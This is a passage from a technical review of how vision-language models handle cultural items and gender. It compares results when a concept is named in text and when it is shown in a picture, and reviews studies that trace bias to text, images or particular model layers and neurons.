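The drop in points grows partly because larger models start with higher text scores. The change is smaller when measured as a proportion. Gemma 3 kept 68% of its text score at 4 billion parameters and 65% at 27 billion, while for Qwen3-VL the share fell from 74% to 60%. A small drop is not always a good sign, since Qwen3-VL 4B had the smallest but could answer only a third of the questions even when given the name.

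GPT-5.2's drop may be somewhat inflated. Nikandrou and colleagues removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, to make sure that the remaining ones required it. GPT-5.2 would probably have answered the removed questions correctly in both versions, so removing them widens the measured difference for that model in particular.

### How separate are text knowledge and recognition?

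GPT-5.2 recognised photographs of 41.0% of the concepts it could describe in text and 18.8% of those it could not. For roughly half of all the concepts, it had some text knowledge but did not recognise the photograph. The other models also recognised concepts more often when they could describe them, by 12 to 27 percentage points.

Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that text knowledge and recognition are largely decoupled, because the correlation between them was only 0.16 to 0.37 and did not strengthen in larger models. But this kind of correlation depends on how many concepts a model can describe:

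r = (M₁ − M₀) / s · √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average recognition scores for concepts the model can and cannot describe, s is the standard deviation of all recognition scores, and p is the share of concepts it can describe. The square root is 0.50 when p is one half but 0.29 for GPT-5.2, which could describe 90.5% of the concepts. The same difference in recognition therefore gives a correlation about 40% lower for GPT-5.2 than for a model that can describe half of them. GPT-5.2 was more than twice as likely to recognise a concept if it could describe it, so "decoupled" seems too strong.

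The description and naming scores are also hard to compare because a description passes if it captures the gist, while full marks for naming require a specific term. A rare name may be hard to produce even without a picture. A useful control would be to describe the instrument's wooden body and flaring bell in words and ask the model what it is called. If a model failed that too, the obstacle would be finding the name rather than processing the image.

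Models do not always need the exact name to answer. If GPT-5.2 could answer only about the things it named, and its knowledge of them was equal to its knowledge of the rest, it would have scored about 30 on the picture questions (0.446 × 67.7), but it scored 40.2. Its knowledge may be better for the concepts it recognises, or a rough identification may be enough to answer. For example, a model that identifies a nadaswaram only as some kind of South Indian oboe could still answer a question about where people play it.

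Some of the drop may occur because photographs leave out information that names provide. Two different stews, for example, can look alike to anyone. Recognition was worst for food and drink, at 24.6% on average, and best for artefacts, at 46.6%. Nikandrou and colleagues tried to keep only pictures that a knowledgeable person could identify, but without human scores it is unclear how much worse people would also do with pictures than with names.

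Scores were consistently highest for North America, followed by Western Europe and East Asia, and much lower for regions such as North Africa and Southeast Asia. However, the North American set has only 19 concepts, and models did well on it with text as well as with pictures. The regional differences therefore don't establish that replacing the name with a picture lowers accuracy more for some cultures than for others.

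### Heritage sites in the Philippines

De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), in *Tanawpamana*, ran a similar comparison within one country. They asked seven models where each of 499 Philippine heritage sites is, giving the site's name in one version of the question and a photograph in the other. The four answer choices were Metro Manila, the rest of Luzon, the Visayas and Mindanao. Always choosing the most common answer would score 34.7%.

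Every model did worse with the photograph. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest drop, from 91.2% to 83.6%, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each fell by 24.0 points.

A separate recognition test suggests this is because most of the models could distinguish different kinds of site but often confused sites of the same kind. Models matched sites with their names, choosing among four options. When the wrong options were different kinds of site, such as a bridge and a fort alongside a church, all seven models scored at least 90%. When all four were of the same kind, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.9% and the others scored between 58.5% and 69.4%.

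De Leon and colleagues also read a sample of Gemini's one-sentence explanations. When Gemini gave the wrong location for a photograph, it had usually mistaken the site for another and given that site's location. This is what we would expect if the model had failed to recognize the site, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

A site's name can reveal its location, which would exaggerate the drop. A church's name may include its town, for example, and De Leon and colleagues standardised ambiguous names such as "Rizal Monument", which several places share. They also cropped added text out of the photographs. Each site has only one photograph, so an unusual angle or poor light could make a familiar building hard to identify.

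The recognition test showed no sign of a disadvantage for Mindanao, the area with the fewest available photographs and official designations. On the harder version, models averaged 69.1% both there and elsewhere. The test included only 52 sites from Mindanao, so the uncertainty is about 8 points either way. The sites with usable photographs online are also probably the better-known ones.

### When the picture adds clues

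*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It uses facts about everyday life in 16 regions, and each question asks which of four regions a fact fits. The text version names a food, sport or custom, while the picture version shows it and replaces the name with a phrase such as "this food". Each version has 21,782 questions.

The 12 models averaged 52.0% on the text version and 69.8% on the picture version. GPT-4o rose from 63.4% to 92.0%. Only two models, both small, did worse with pictures. The average results fill in the two-by-two table as follows:

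| | Right with the picture | Wrong with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the name** | 42.2% | 9.8% |
| **Wrong with the name** | 27.6% | 20.3% |

In CulturalBind, the common mismatch was a right answer in text and a wrong one with the picture. Here it was the reverse.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Nikandrou and colleagues chose facts that a photograph cannot show, so the picture could help only by identifying the concept. Tan and colleagues asked for the region. Their picture replaced the food's name but also added information about the place, since clothing, buildings or the landscape may suggest the region even to a model that does not recognise the food.

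The names carried little information. Some were as general as "spicy potatoes", which could describe dishes in many countries, while a picture made to show the Spanish version can include a particular sauce and style of serving. The benefit of pictures also varied by topic, at about 26 points for questions about family and education and 5 points for those about working life.

The pictures may have contained more regional clues than ordinary photographs do, because an image generator produced all 4,916 from prompts that included the region as well as the answer. To check, Tan and colleagues tested three models with real photographs for 100 of the facts. Accuracy averaged 76.3% with the photographs and 74.7% with the generated pictures, so the high scores do not depend on artificial images. But people had chosen the photographs to represent the concept well, and the photographs could also include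 regional clues. Accuracy was only 55.0% with pictures of the same facts from an older generator, which shows how much the result depends on the pictures.

Clues about place help a model identify a cultural item only when they match the item. In the ConfusedTourist test, flags or landmarks added to a picture mislead models about the cultural item it shows. A model that identifies a Vietnamese soup partly by the street behind it could misidentify the soup if the Eiffel Tower stood there instead. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs would then overstate how well it recognizes the soup itself. This kind of error can occur even if the model has no preference for particular words, because the misleading evidence is in the picture.

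*BLEnD-Vis* also shows whether pictures help some regions more than others:

| Region | Text version | Picture version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| Greece | 48.4% | 74.6% |
| Ethiopia | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| Algeria | 36.8% | 53.3% |

Adding pictures narrowed the gap. The bias ratio between the United States and Ethiopia fell from 2.07 to 1.25, and between the United States and Algeria from 2.11 to 1.52. Part of the gap without pictures may come from models defaulting to well-represented countries, and pictures provide evidence for choosing another.

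### Seeing a scene without knowing what it means

Memes combine familiar images with references that an outsider may miss. In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to explain 1,253 Chinese and English memes, mostly from anime, games and related online communities. They checked each explanation in four categories: the visible content, the identity of the characters, the background knowledge and the point of the joke. An explanation passed a category only if it covered every item on that category's checklist.

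All 26 models covered the visible content more often than the background knowledge, by 14.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, covered the visible content for 92.3% of the memes and the background knowledge for 69.7%. In one example, a model correctly described an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette but missed that he was the strategist Zhuge Liang. The meme mocks Zhuge Liang's mourning for a rival as a performance.

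This result is compatible with CulturalBind, because describing the official's robes requires no knowledge of who he is. The score for visible content therefore does not measure recognition in Nikandrou and colleagues' sense. The identity score comes closer to measuring it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 74.6%, much nearer to its score for knowledge than to its score for visible content. Both studies suggest that models often process how something looks without connecting it to the right name.

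*MemeBench* always included the meme, so it cannot show whether a model lacked the background knowledge or had it but the picture did not trigger it. Asking in text alone whom Zhuge Liang mourned, and why people doubted his grief, would help to separate the two. In a median of 13.0% of responses, the explanation identified the characters but lacked the background, so the model either did not know the relevant fact or did not mention it.

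The gap between the two languages was also largest for identity and knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.9 points lower on Chinese memes than on English ones for visible content, but 20.2 points lower for identity and 22.2 for knowledge. The Chinese memes came from a different website and included more anime and games, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of culture. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the checklists from human explanations and was one of two judges. Requiring both judges to agree limits any advantage this gave it, and the two judges ranked the 26 models almost identically.

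### Right answers without the picture

A model may score high on picture questions without using the pictures. A blind baseline tests this by asking the picture version of a question without the picture, so that the model has neither the image nor the name of what it shows.

Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, wrote 5,095 multiple-choice questions about what people in 394 culturally varied pictures think, feel or intend. They tested three generations of Qwen models with and without the pictures. These are the results for the pictures taken from CulturalVQA, an earlier cultural benchmark:

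| Model | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 39.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Guessing would score 25%. The oldest model had the lowest scores but scored 21 points higher with the picture. The newer models gained about one point or less, so their scores of around 95% provide almost no evidence that they can interpret people's behaviour in pictures from different cultures.

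Al Nazi and colleagues trace the problem to the correct answers, which tended to be positive because reviewers had removed questions that showed people in an undignified way. A model trained to be helpful and polite could do well by choosing the kindest option. For instance, if a question asked why a guest had bowed, "to show respect" would be a safe choice in almost any country.

Human checks did not catch this problem. Two raters judged whether each of 533 sampled questions required the picture, and Al Nazi and colleagues took the raters' 76.7% agreement as support for the test. But agreement between raters doesn't show that a model needs the picture. Shuffling the answers did not reveal the problem either, because changing the order doesn't change which option is kindest.

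Such shortcuts can also hide a cultural gap. If a model reaches 94% on every culture by choosing polite answers, its bias ratio will be close to 1 even if it interprets one culture's pictures far more accurately than another's. It would be better to compare how many points the picture adds for each culture, provided the blind score leaves room for a gain.

CulturalBind is partly protected against guessing because Nikandrou and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture. Other models might still guess some of the remaining answers from the text. For example, a question about "this wind instrument" at weddings already narrows the possible answers.

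### When the words outweigh the picture

A model may also register what is in a picture and still give the answer its language prior favours. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using captions with one word missing. In one caption, the missing word is the game some women are playing on a beach. The picture shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball, but a model may fill in "volleyball" because the word "beach" makes it likely.

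They measured the strength of the prior by giving the model only the text:

prior = P(its own answer) / (P(its own answer) + P(correct answer))

Suppose a caption about a woman in traditional dress leads a model to give "kimono" a probability of 0.30 and the correct word, "hanbok", a probability of 0.02. The prior for "kimono" is then 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. To reverse that preference, the picture would have to provide strong evidence for the Korean garment.

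Fang and colleagues looked at captions that models had completed wrongly from the text alone. Adding the picture corrected the answer in some cases, but in others the model kept its wrong word. The researchers then asked four models simple questions about the picture. When the models had kept the wrong word, they still confirmed that the correct thing was present in 64% to 93% of cases, but they rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30%. When the picture had corrected the answer, they rejected false statements in 53% to 61% of cases.

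The format of the questions may explain part of this contrast. The right answer was "yes" to every question about what the picture showed and "no" to every question about misleading alternatives. A model inclined to say yes would therefore seem good at recognizing what was in the picture and bad at rejecting the alternatives. But this inclination alone cannot explain why models rejected false statements more often when seeing the picture had corrected their answers.

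Models still completed some captions incorrectly even when they answered all the questions about the picture correctly. Five models completed 92.6% to 98.3% of such captions correctly when the prior was below 0.99, and 89.9% to 95.6% when it was higher. All five did worse with the higher prior, but the differences were small, from 1.8 to 7.8 points, and some groups had only about 50 captions.

Rewording a caption without changing its content could also change the answer. In one pair, a woman holds a mushroom "up to" a girl in the first version and "in front of" her in the second. Fang and colleagues selected such pairs to show that the effect can occur, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common it is.

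None of these captions tested cultural knowledge. The same problem could plausibly affect cultural items, because language models favour names from well-documented cultures. OLMo-7B, for example, associated kimonos with South Koreans. If a model makes this mistake when shown a picture of a hanbok, a paired test will count it as a recognition failure, even though the vision encoder may have represented the hanbok correctly. Adding yes/no questions about the garment, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, would help distinguish a failure to recognise the garment from a bias in naming it.

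More text does not always help a model use the picture. When Wang and colleagues gave four models web search results about the memes, the models' explanations covered more of the identities and background knowledge. But they covered less of the visible content in all eight comparisons, by up to 9.0 points.

### When missing captions cause a recognition failure

A paired test can show that a model fails to recall from a picture a fact it can give when asked in text, but not which training data caused the failure. Suppose a model's training data includes articles about makloube and hundreds of photographs of the dish, all captioned "rice with meat". The model could answer questions about makloube by name and fail when a photograph replaces the name. This would look like a problem with vision, but better captions for the same photographs might fix it. By the definition used here, the failure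 would be text-origin bias.

If the training data contained no photographs of makloube, the model would give the same pair of answers, and the cause would be visual-data bias. Reporting bias may make the first situation common, but the scores don't show which of the two situations produced the answers.

Some evidence suggests that a model can fail because it has not linked what it sees to the right name. Nikandrou and colleagues often corrected a naming error by using one labelled picture to change only the last layer of the language backbone, and the correction usually carried over to another photograph of the same concept. The vision encoder had not changed, so it must already have represented the two photographs similarly. But the change may also have made the model more likely to give that name to other objects of the same kind.

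Tan and colleagues found that training on text alone can improve answers about pictures. After they trained four models on the text version of some *BLEnD-Vis* questions, average accuracy on the picture version of other questions rose from 70.6% to 86.7%. Much of this came from PaliGemma 2, which gained 39.9 points, while the other three models gained 8.2 points on average. Training on the picture version raised text accuracy by only 4.0 points. The test questions covered different facts, so the models may have learned more about how to handle this type of question than about the cultures.

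CulturalBind and *BLEnD-Vis* use only English, so a model that answers the text version of a question incorrectly may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it from an English name. This is most likely with rarely documented concepts, because English text about them is scarce and often spells their names in several ways.

To find the cause of a recognition failure, researchers would need to change the training data, as in the Milad Tower example. They could do this for concepts that a model answers questions about correctly when given the name but incorrectly when given a picture. If adding the names to existing captions fixed the failure, and adding more photographs with vague captions did not, the captions would be the cause.

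## Tracing bias inside a trained model

Changing the training data is the most direct way to find the cause of a failure, but retraining a large model is expensive. Researchers can instead change a trained model's input or overwrite the output of one component, then measure how much the bias changes. Most of this work concerns gender, because swapping "man" for "woman" is easier than swapping one culture for another.

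Such experiments can show which parts of a model carry a bias to its output, but not what the model learned the bias from. A vision encoder, for example, may carry an association it learned from captions.

### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of an input change into the part that passes through a chosen component, called the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. The mediator can be a single layer or a whole encoder. Let Y(x, m) be the model's output for input x when the mediator is in state m, and let M(x) be the state that input x normally produces. To compare an original input x with a changed input x′, researchers run the model four times:

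1. They use the original input and leave the mediator alone, which gives Y(x, M(x)).
2. They use the changed input and leave the mediator alone, which gives Y(x′, M(x′)). The difference from run 1 is the total effect.
3. They use the changed input but hold the mediator in its old state, which gives Y(x′, M(x)). The difference from run 1 is the direct effect.
4. They use the original input but put the mediator in its new state, which gives Y(x, M(x′)). The difference from run 1 is the indirect effect.

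Suppose a captioning model receives a photograph of a woman in a hanbok and gives the wrong word "kimono" a probability of 0.40 when the prompt mentions Asia and 0.10 when it doesn't. The total effect of removing the mention is −0.30. If researchers remove the mention but keep layer 20 in the state it had with the mention, the probability is 0.32, a direct effect of −0.08. If they keep the mention but set layer 20 to the state it has without the mention, the probability is 0.20, an indirect effect of −0.20. Most of the effect therefore passes through layer 20. The direct and indirect effects add up to −0.28 rather than −0.30 because the effect of layer 20 can depend on the state of the rest of the model.

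### Gender bias in an object detector

In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GLIP, a model that takes a picture and a list of object names, such as "teddy bear", "handbag" and "fork", and marks where each object appears.

Their bias score uses false alarms, cases where GLIP reports an object that is not there. For each object, they took the absolute difference between the false-alarm rates in pictures of men and pictures of women, then added up these differences. If GLIP wrongly reported a handbag in 6% of the women's pictures and 2% of the men's, handbags would add 0.04 to the score. On MS-COCO photographs the score was 1.434 over 66 objects, an average difference of about two percentage points per object. On a second collection, PASCAL-Sentence, GLIP tended to wrongly report furniture and pets more often in pictures of women, and vehicles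 more often in pictures of men.

Weng and colleagues masked the pixels showing people to test the image input, and replaced "man" or "woman" with "person" to test the text input.

| Change to the input | MS-COCO | PASCAL-Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Gender words replaced with "person" | 1.212 | 0.720 |
| People masked | 0.967 | 0.664 |

Masking people lowered the MS-COCO score by 33%, and using neutral words lowered it by 15%. Doing both lowered it by more than either change alone, but by less than the sum of the two.

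Even an unbiased model would score above zero, because chance differences between the two sets of pictures always add to the score. When Weng and colleagues randomly split the MS-COCO pictures of men in half and compared the halves, the score was 0.278. The same test on the pictures of women gave 0.359.

The researchers then used the image encoder's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the picture, as the mediator. Changing the state of these heads alone achieved about 53% of the reduction in bias that came from masking people. In the fusion encoder, where image and text features interact, the largest indirect effect on MS-COCO was 0.260 for masking people and 0.189 for using neutral words.

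A bias-reduction experiment also ranked the image encoder above the text encoder as a source of bias. Blending each face with one of the opposite gender inside the image encoder lowered the bias score on MS-COCO by 22%, while the equivalent treatment of gender words in the text encoder lowered it by 8%. Detection accuracy hardly changed.

However, the comparison between images and text is uneven because masking removes a person's clothes, posture and surroundings within the outline, while the text change affects only a gender word. Masking could also lower the score without making GLIP fairer. If the false-alarm rates for handbags fell from 6% for women and 2% for men to 3% and 1%, GLIP would still make this error three times as often with women, but handbags would add only half as much to the score.

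### Why this fits with the backbone experiments

The result for GLIP is compatible with the finding that replacing a language backbone changes how a model responds to pictures, because the two studies changed different things. Ananthram and colleagues replaced a language model along with everything it had learned from text, while Weng and colleagues left GLIP's weights unchanged and removed a cue from its input. Weng and colleagues found that the cue comes mainly from the picture, which is unsurprising because a list of object names contains little information about the person shown. They acknowledge that the text's simplicity probably reduced its measured effect.

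GLIP's associations with the cue could still come from text, because its training data included captioned web pictures. If those captions mentioned sofas more often when a woman was in the picture, GLIP could have learned to predict sofas near women. Masking the woman would then lower the bias score even though the association came from the captions.

GLIP also performs a different task. It only marks objects from a list, so it doesn't have the kind of language prior that Fang and colleagues measured with incomplete captions.

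Finally, gender differs from culture in that a detector can pick up signs of gender from hair or clothing without having learned any rare words, while naming a dish such as makloube depends on having learned the word.

### Treating one encoder and freezing the other

Another way to locate bias is to apply the same debiasing method to each encoder in turn while keeping the other frozen. If debiasing the vision encoder reduces the model's bias more than debiasing the text encoder does, researchers conclude that the vision encoder was more biased.

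Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, did this with CLIP and PaliGemma 2. They labelled captioned celebrity portraits as typical or atypical of the person's gender, based on features such as beards, smiles and glasses, and trained on the atypical ones. They then tested whether the models could identify the gender of people at work, in pictures with one person and pictures with two. The table gives average accuracy, then the gap between men and women in percentage points.

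| Part trained | CLIP, one person | CLIP, two people | PaliGemma 2, one person | PaliGemma 2, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 6 | 56% / 30 | 63% / 33 | 68% / 45 |
| Text side | 94% / 5 | 57% / 17 | 99% / 1 | 75% / 7 |
| Vision encoder | 97% / 0 | 58% / 8 | 40% / 3 | 56% / 18 |
| Both | 97% / 0 | 63% / 7 | 97% / 1 | 81% / 10 |

Kavuri and colleagues reduced the gap more by training the vision encoder in CLIP and the text side in PaliGemma 2. They conclude that these are the more biased parts of the two models.

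For PaliGemma 2 with one person, training either the vision encoder or the text side nearly closed the gap, so the evidence comes mostly from accuracy. Training the vision encoder lowered accuracy from 63% to 40%, while training the text side raised it to 99%.

A second treatment, which used about a third of the data, produced the same ranking of encoders. But in CLIP's two-person test, training the text side widened the gap from 30 points to 37. A third treatment, tried only on CLIP, damaged the model. With the text side treated, the gap in the two-person test was only 8 points, but accuracy had fallen to 6%, and a model that is nearly always wrong about both men and women will have a small gap whether or not it is biased.

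The design assumes that a treatment works equally well on both encoders. PaliGemma 2's text side has about 2.5 billion parameters and its vision encoder 0.5 billion, so training the text side can change the model more. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that this size difference explains their result.

It also assumes that training an encoder removes bias from that encoder. But the text side of a model can learn to compensate for a frozen vision encoder that represents men and women unequally well. The component whose training reduces bias the most may therefore not be the one that caused it.

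### Replacing activations one layer at a time

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, traced gender bias through individual layers of eight generative models. They asked each model about people in different occupations, with questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", then changed the gender in the question and kept the same photograph. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations (the numbers the layer passes on) with a blend of those from the two questions and measured how much the model's answer changed.

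The table shows each layer's effect as a share of the total effect of changing the gender word. The measurements use photographs from FACET, a dataset of people labelled by occupation.

| Model | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
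| InstructBLIP, 7 billion | 11% | 39% | 50% | about 0% |
| InstructBLIP, 13 billion | 5% | 25% | 37% | about 0% |

Shares above 100% mean that the rest of the effect had the opposite sign. Zhao, Wang and colleagues conclude that answers are most sensitive to changes in the language layers.

The design favours the language layers because only the question changed, which may explain why this result seems to reverse the one for GLIP. LLaVA's vision encoder receives only the photograph, so its activations should be identical for both questions and replacing them should have no effect. The reported shares of 34% to 79% for its vision layers therefore probably reflect something other than the gender word, such as the way the shares were calculated. The near-zero values for InstructBLIP are what the design should produce.

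A fairer comparison would also change the gender of the person in the photograph while keeping the question the same. Researchers could then compare how bias travels through the model from the picture and from the text.

The pattern was also unstable. In the smaller InstructBLIP model, vision layers had the larger effect when the question did not mention an occupation. In another check, the share for LLaVA's language layer 31 ranged from 58% to 96%, depending on how Zhao, Wang and colleagues reduced its activations to a single number.

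They then weakened six layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model to test whether layers with large effects were good targets for reducing bias. The correlation between a layer's effect and the resulting change in bias was only 0.33. Weakening language layer 16, which had the second-largest effect of the six, changed the bias score by 0.003. Weakening the vision layers changed it by 0.16 to 0.18, possibly because the model could no longer process images well and answered "no" by default. Six layers are too few to establish a correlation, but the result for layer 16 shows that a large effect alone does not make a layer a good target.

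### Neurons that respond to particular cultures

In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons sensitive to culture in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They used CVQA's questions about images, translated into English, and sorted the dataset's country-language pairs into 25 cultural groups. Some groups are broad, such as one that combines all the Spanish-speaking countries, including Spain and Mexico.

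A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer of the language decoder computes for each token. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues used half of the questions to find culture-sensitive neurons and the other half to test those neurons. They recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning above zero, on the questions in the first half that the model answered correctly.

They compared five ways of selecting neurons. Their own method scores a neuron by

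P₁ − P₂

where P₁ is the share of tokens on which it is active for the group that activates it most often, and P₂ is the share for the runner-up. A neuron active on 30% of the tokens for India and 18% for Indonesia, with lower shares for all other groups, would score 0.12 and belong to India. For each group, they selected 1% of all the decoder's neurons of this kind, which is about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

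They then set the selected neurons to zero and asked the remaining questions. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Questions about the same group | Questions about other groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.5 | −0.6 | −4.9 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.3 | −0.7 | −3.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. In one example, the model recognised tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery, with random neurons switched off, but chose a wrong answer when the neurons selected for India were switched off. Choosing the most active neurons did not produce a culture-specific effect, so the contrast between groups matters. The evidence for LLaVA is weak, since switching off random neurons lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points.

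Results for individual groups are less reliable than the averages, because many groups have only 100 to 200 test questions. When Zhao, Choenni and colleagues divided India by language, switching off the neurons for Marathi raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by 4 points. They suggest that some of the selected neurons had been harmful, but there were only 101 Marathi questions, so the gain is about four answers.

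It is also unclear where the neurons lie. The paper's introduction places them mainly in the middle and late layers, but its results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show clusters in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28, with few neurons in deeper layers. Pangea-7B has a similar distribution, probably because its backbone is a predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. In LLaVA, the paper's own method selected relatively more neurons from the early layers, while another method selected mostly from the middle and late ones. The location therefore depends on the model and the selection method.

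### Do neurons in the language decoder prove that the bias came from text?

Finding culture-sensitive neurons in the language decoder does not show that a model learned its cultural knowledge from text. The decoder also processes the image, and Zhao, Choenni and colleagues counted activity on both image and text tokens. An image often takes up hundreds of tokens and a short question only a few dozen, so a neuron could be classed as culture-sensitive mainly because it responds to something visual, such as the colours of a sari.

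Developers often train the decoder together with the vision encoder on captioned pictures, so the decoder may have acquired some of its culture-sensitive neurons, or changed what they respond to, after text-only pretraining. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues examined only the decoder, so they could not have found any such neurons in the vision encoder.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that process only text also have culture-specific neurons, mainly in their upper layers. About 57% of these neurons were not also specific to a language. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 language models on mythology. Copying a model's internal state from a question about one culture into its processing of a question about another often made the model prefer a name from the first culture. The effect was strongest in the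 last quarter of the network, where the preference switched in a median of 75% of cases.

Text is therefore a plausible source of the culture-sensitive neurons in vision-language models. Researchers could test this by giving the language backbone, before any image training, the same questions with the names of the objects in place of the pictures. If the same neurons were active and switching them off caused the same errors, text-only pretraining probably produced them. If the neurons became culture-sensitive only after image training, researchers would still need to separate the effect of the captions from that of the photographs.

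The experiment also does not explain why models do better on some cultures than on others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 74% of the test questions correctly for Singapore and 42% for Japan. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues selected the same number of neurons for every group, so they could not tell whether the model uses fewer neurons for some cultures. Switching neurons off shows that the model uses them for one group's questions, but the model may do poorly on a culture because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which this method would not reveal.

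In Kavuri and colleagues' experiment, retraining CLIP's vision encoder produced the larger improvement. But captions as well as pictures had shaped that encoder, so the result does not mean that pictures caused the bias.

### From training pairs to model associations

Tracing a model's bias to its source requires evidence about its training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label the apparent gender of people in 107.5 million pictures from a dataset used to train several CLIP models. They then compared these labels with the words in the captions.

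Researchers studied 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "client". For each one, they found the training pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to test pictures of women or of men. The two measures had correlations of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures, and the share in the training data explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations.

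This is good evidence that the model learned much of its gender bias from its training pairs, although Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered data. It fits the finding by Ghate and colleagues that a CLIP model's training dataset predicts its bias better than its design does. But neither study separates captions from pictures, as two hypothetical datasets show:

| Dataset | Men captioned "sailor" | Women captioned "sailor" | Women sailors captioned "woman on a boat" | Share of women for "sailor" |
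|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 50 | 400 | 10% |
| B | 450 | 50 | 0 | 10% |

New captions for the existing pictures would correct the imbalance in dataset A, but dataset B needs more pictures of women. Girrbach and colleagues' measure has the same value for both datasets, so it cannot show whether bias comes from the text or the pictures.

An attempt to link CLIP's racial associations to the training data was inconclusive because too few of the category words appeared with people who were not white. A similar analysis for culture would need enough examples from each group.

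### A text stage in image generation

Researchers can isolate a text stage in image generators because many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before creating the picture. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each in English without a location and in 31 combinations of language and place.

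In all three systems, the revised prompts for the United States were closest in meaning to those with no location. To check whether the revisions reduced a place to a few stock details, Urman and colleagues found the ten added words most distinctive of each place and counted how many of its revised prompts contained at least one. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, 77% to 96% did. Words such as "snow" and "chalet" appeared even in prompts about unrelated subjects. Revisions added pyramids for Egypt and sombreros for Mexico.

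This flattening was strongest for some rich European countries and among the weakest for Romania, so it does not fit a simple division between Western and non-Western cultures.

To test whether the revisions changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and revised prompts from GPT-Image to two image generators that do not rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They used prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers then calculated a flattening score from the descriptions. The score combines the share of distinctive words in the vocabulary with the share of prompts in which the most distinctive words appear.

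| Image generator | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Lightning | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The revised prompts added kangaroos and the outback to pictures of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones to pictures of the United Kingdom. Most of these details were not distinctive of the pictures made from the original prompts. India was a partial exception, because the generators produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and the revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

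Some of the increase might come from the revised prompts simply being more detailed, regardless of what the details are. Expanding each prompt to the same length without adding cultural clichés would help test this. The model that described the pictures could also be biased, but it described both sets, and an informal check of 150 descriptions found no invented cultural details.

Urman and colleagues extended the test to Switzerland to separate the effects of revising a prompt from those of translating it. They compared pictures made from German, French or Italian prompts, from English prompts ending in "in Switzerland", and from revised versions of those English prompts. Revision added details such as lederhosen and fondue, while translation mostly changed things unrelated to culture, such as billboards.

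These tests changed the text and kept the image generator the same, so the added stereotypes are text-origin bias. The tests do not show where the revising model learned to associate Finland with snow. Its training text is a likely source, but photographs of Finnish winters could have contributed if the model was also trained on images.

A similar test would work for training captions that a model has rewritten, such as Qwen's. Researchers could train one model on the original captions and another on the rewritten ones, using the same photographs, then compare the two models to see how much bias the rewriting adds.

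## Reducing the bias at each point of entry

Earlier experiments tested two changes to a model's main training: balancing the languages in the backbone's training text, and training on worldwide image-text pairs before finishing in English. Both are expensive because they require training a large model from the start. Prompting in a local language costs almost nothing but helps only some models. At intermediate cost, developers can rewrite captions, fine-tune a finished model on new examples, edit its weights or give it extra information when it answers.

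### Rewriting captions before translation

Translated captions keep the English writers' choices of what to mention. In *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) changed those choices before translating the captions. They kept the same photographs, so their method addresses bias that originates in the text.

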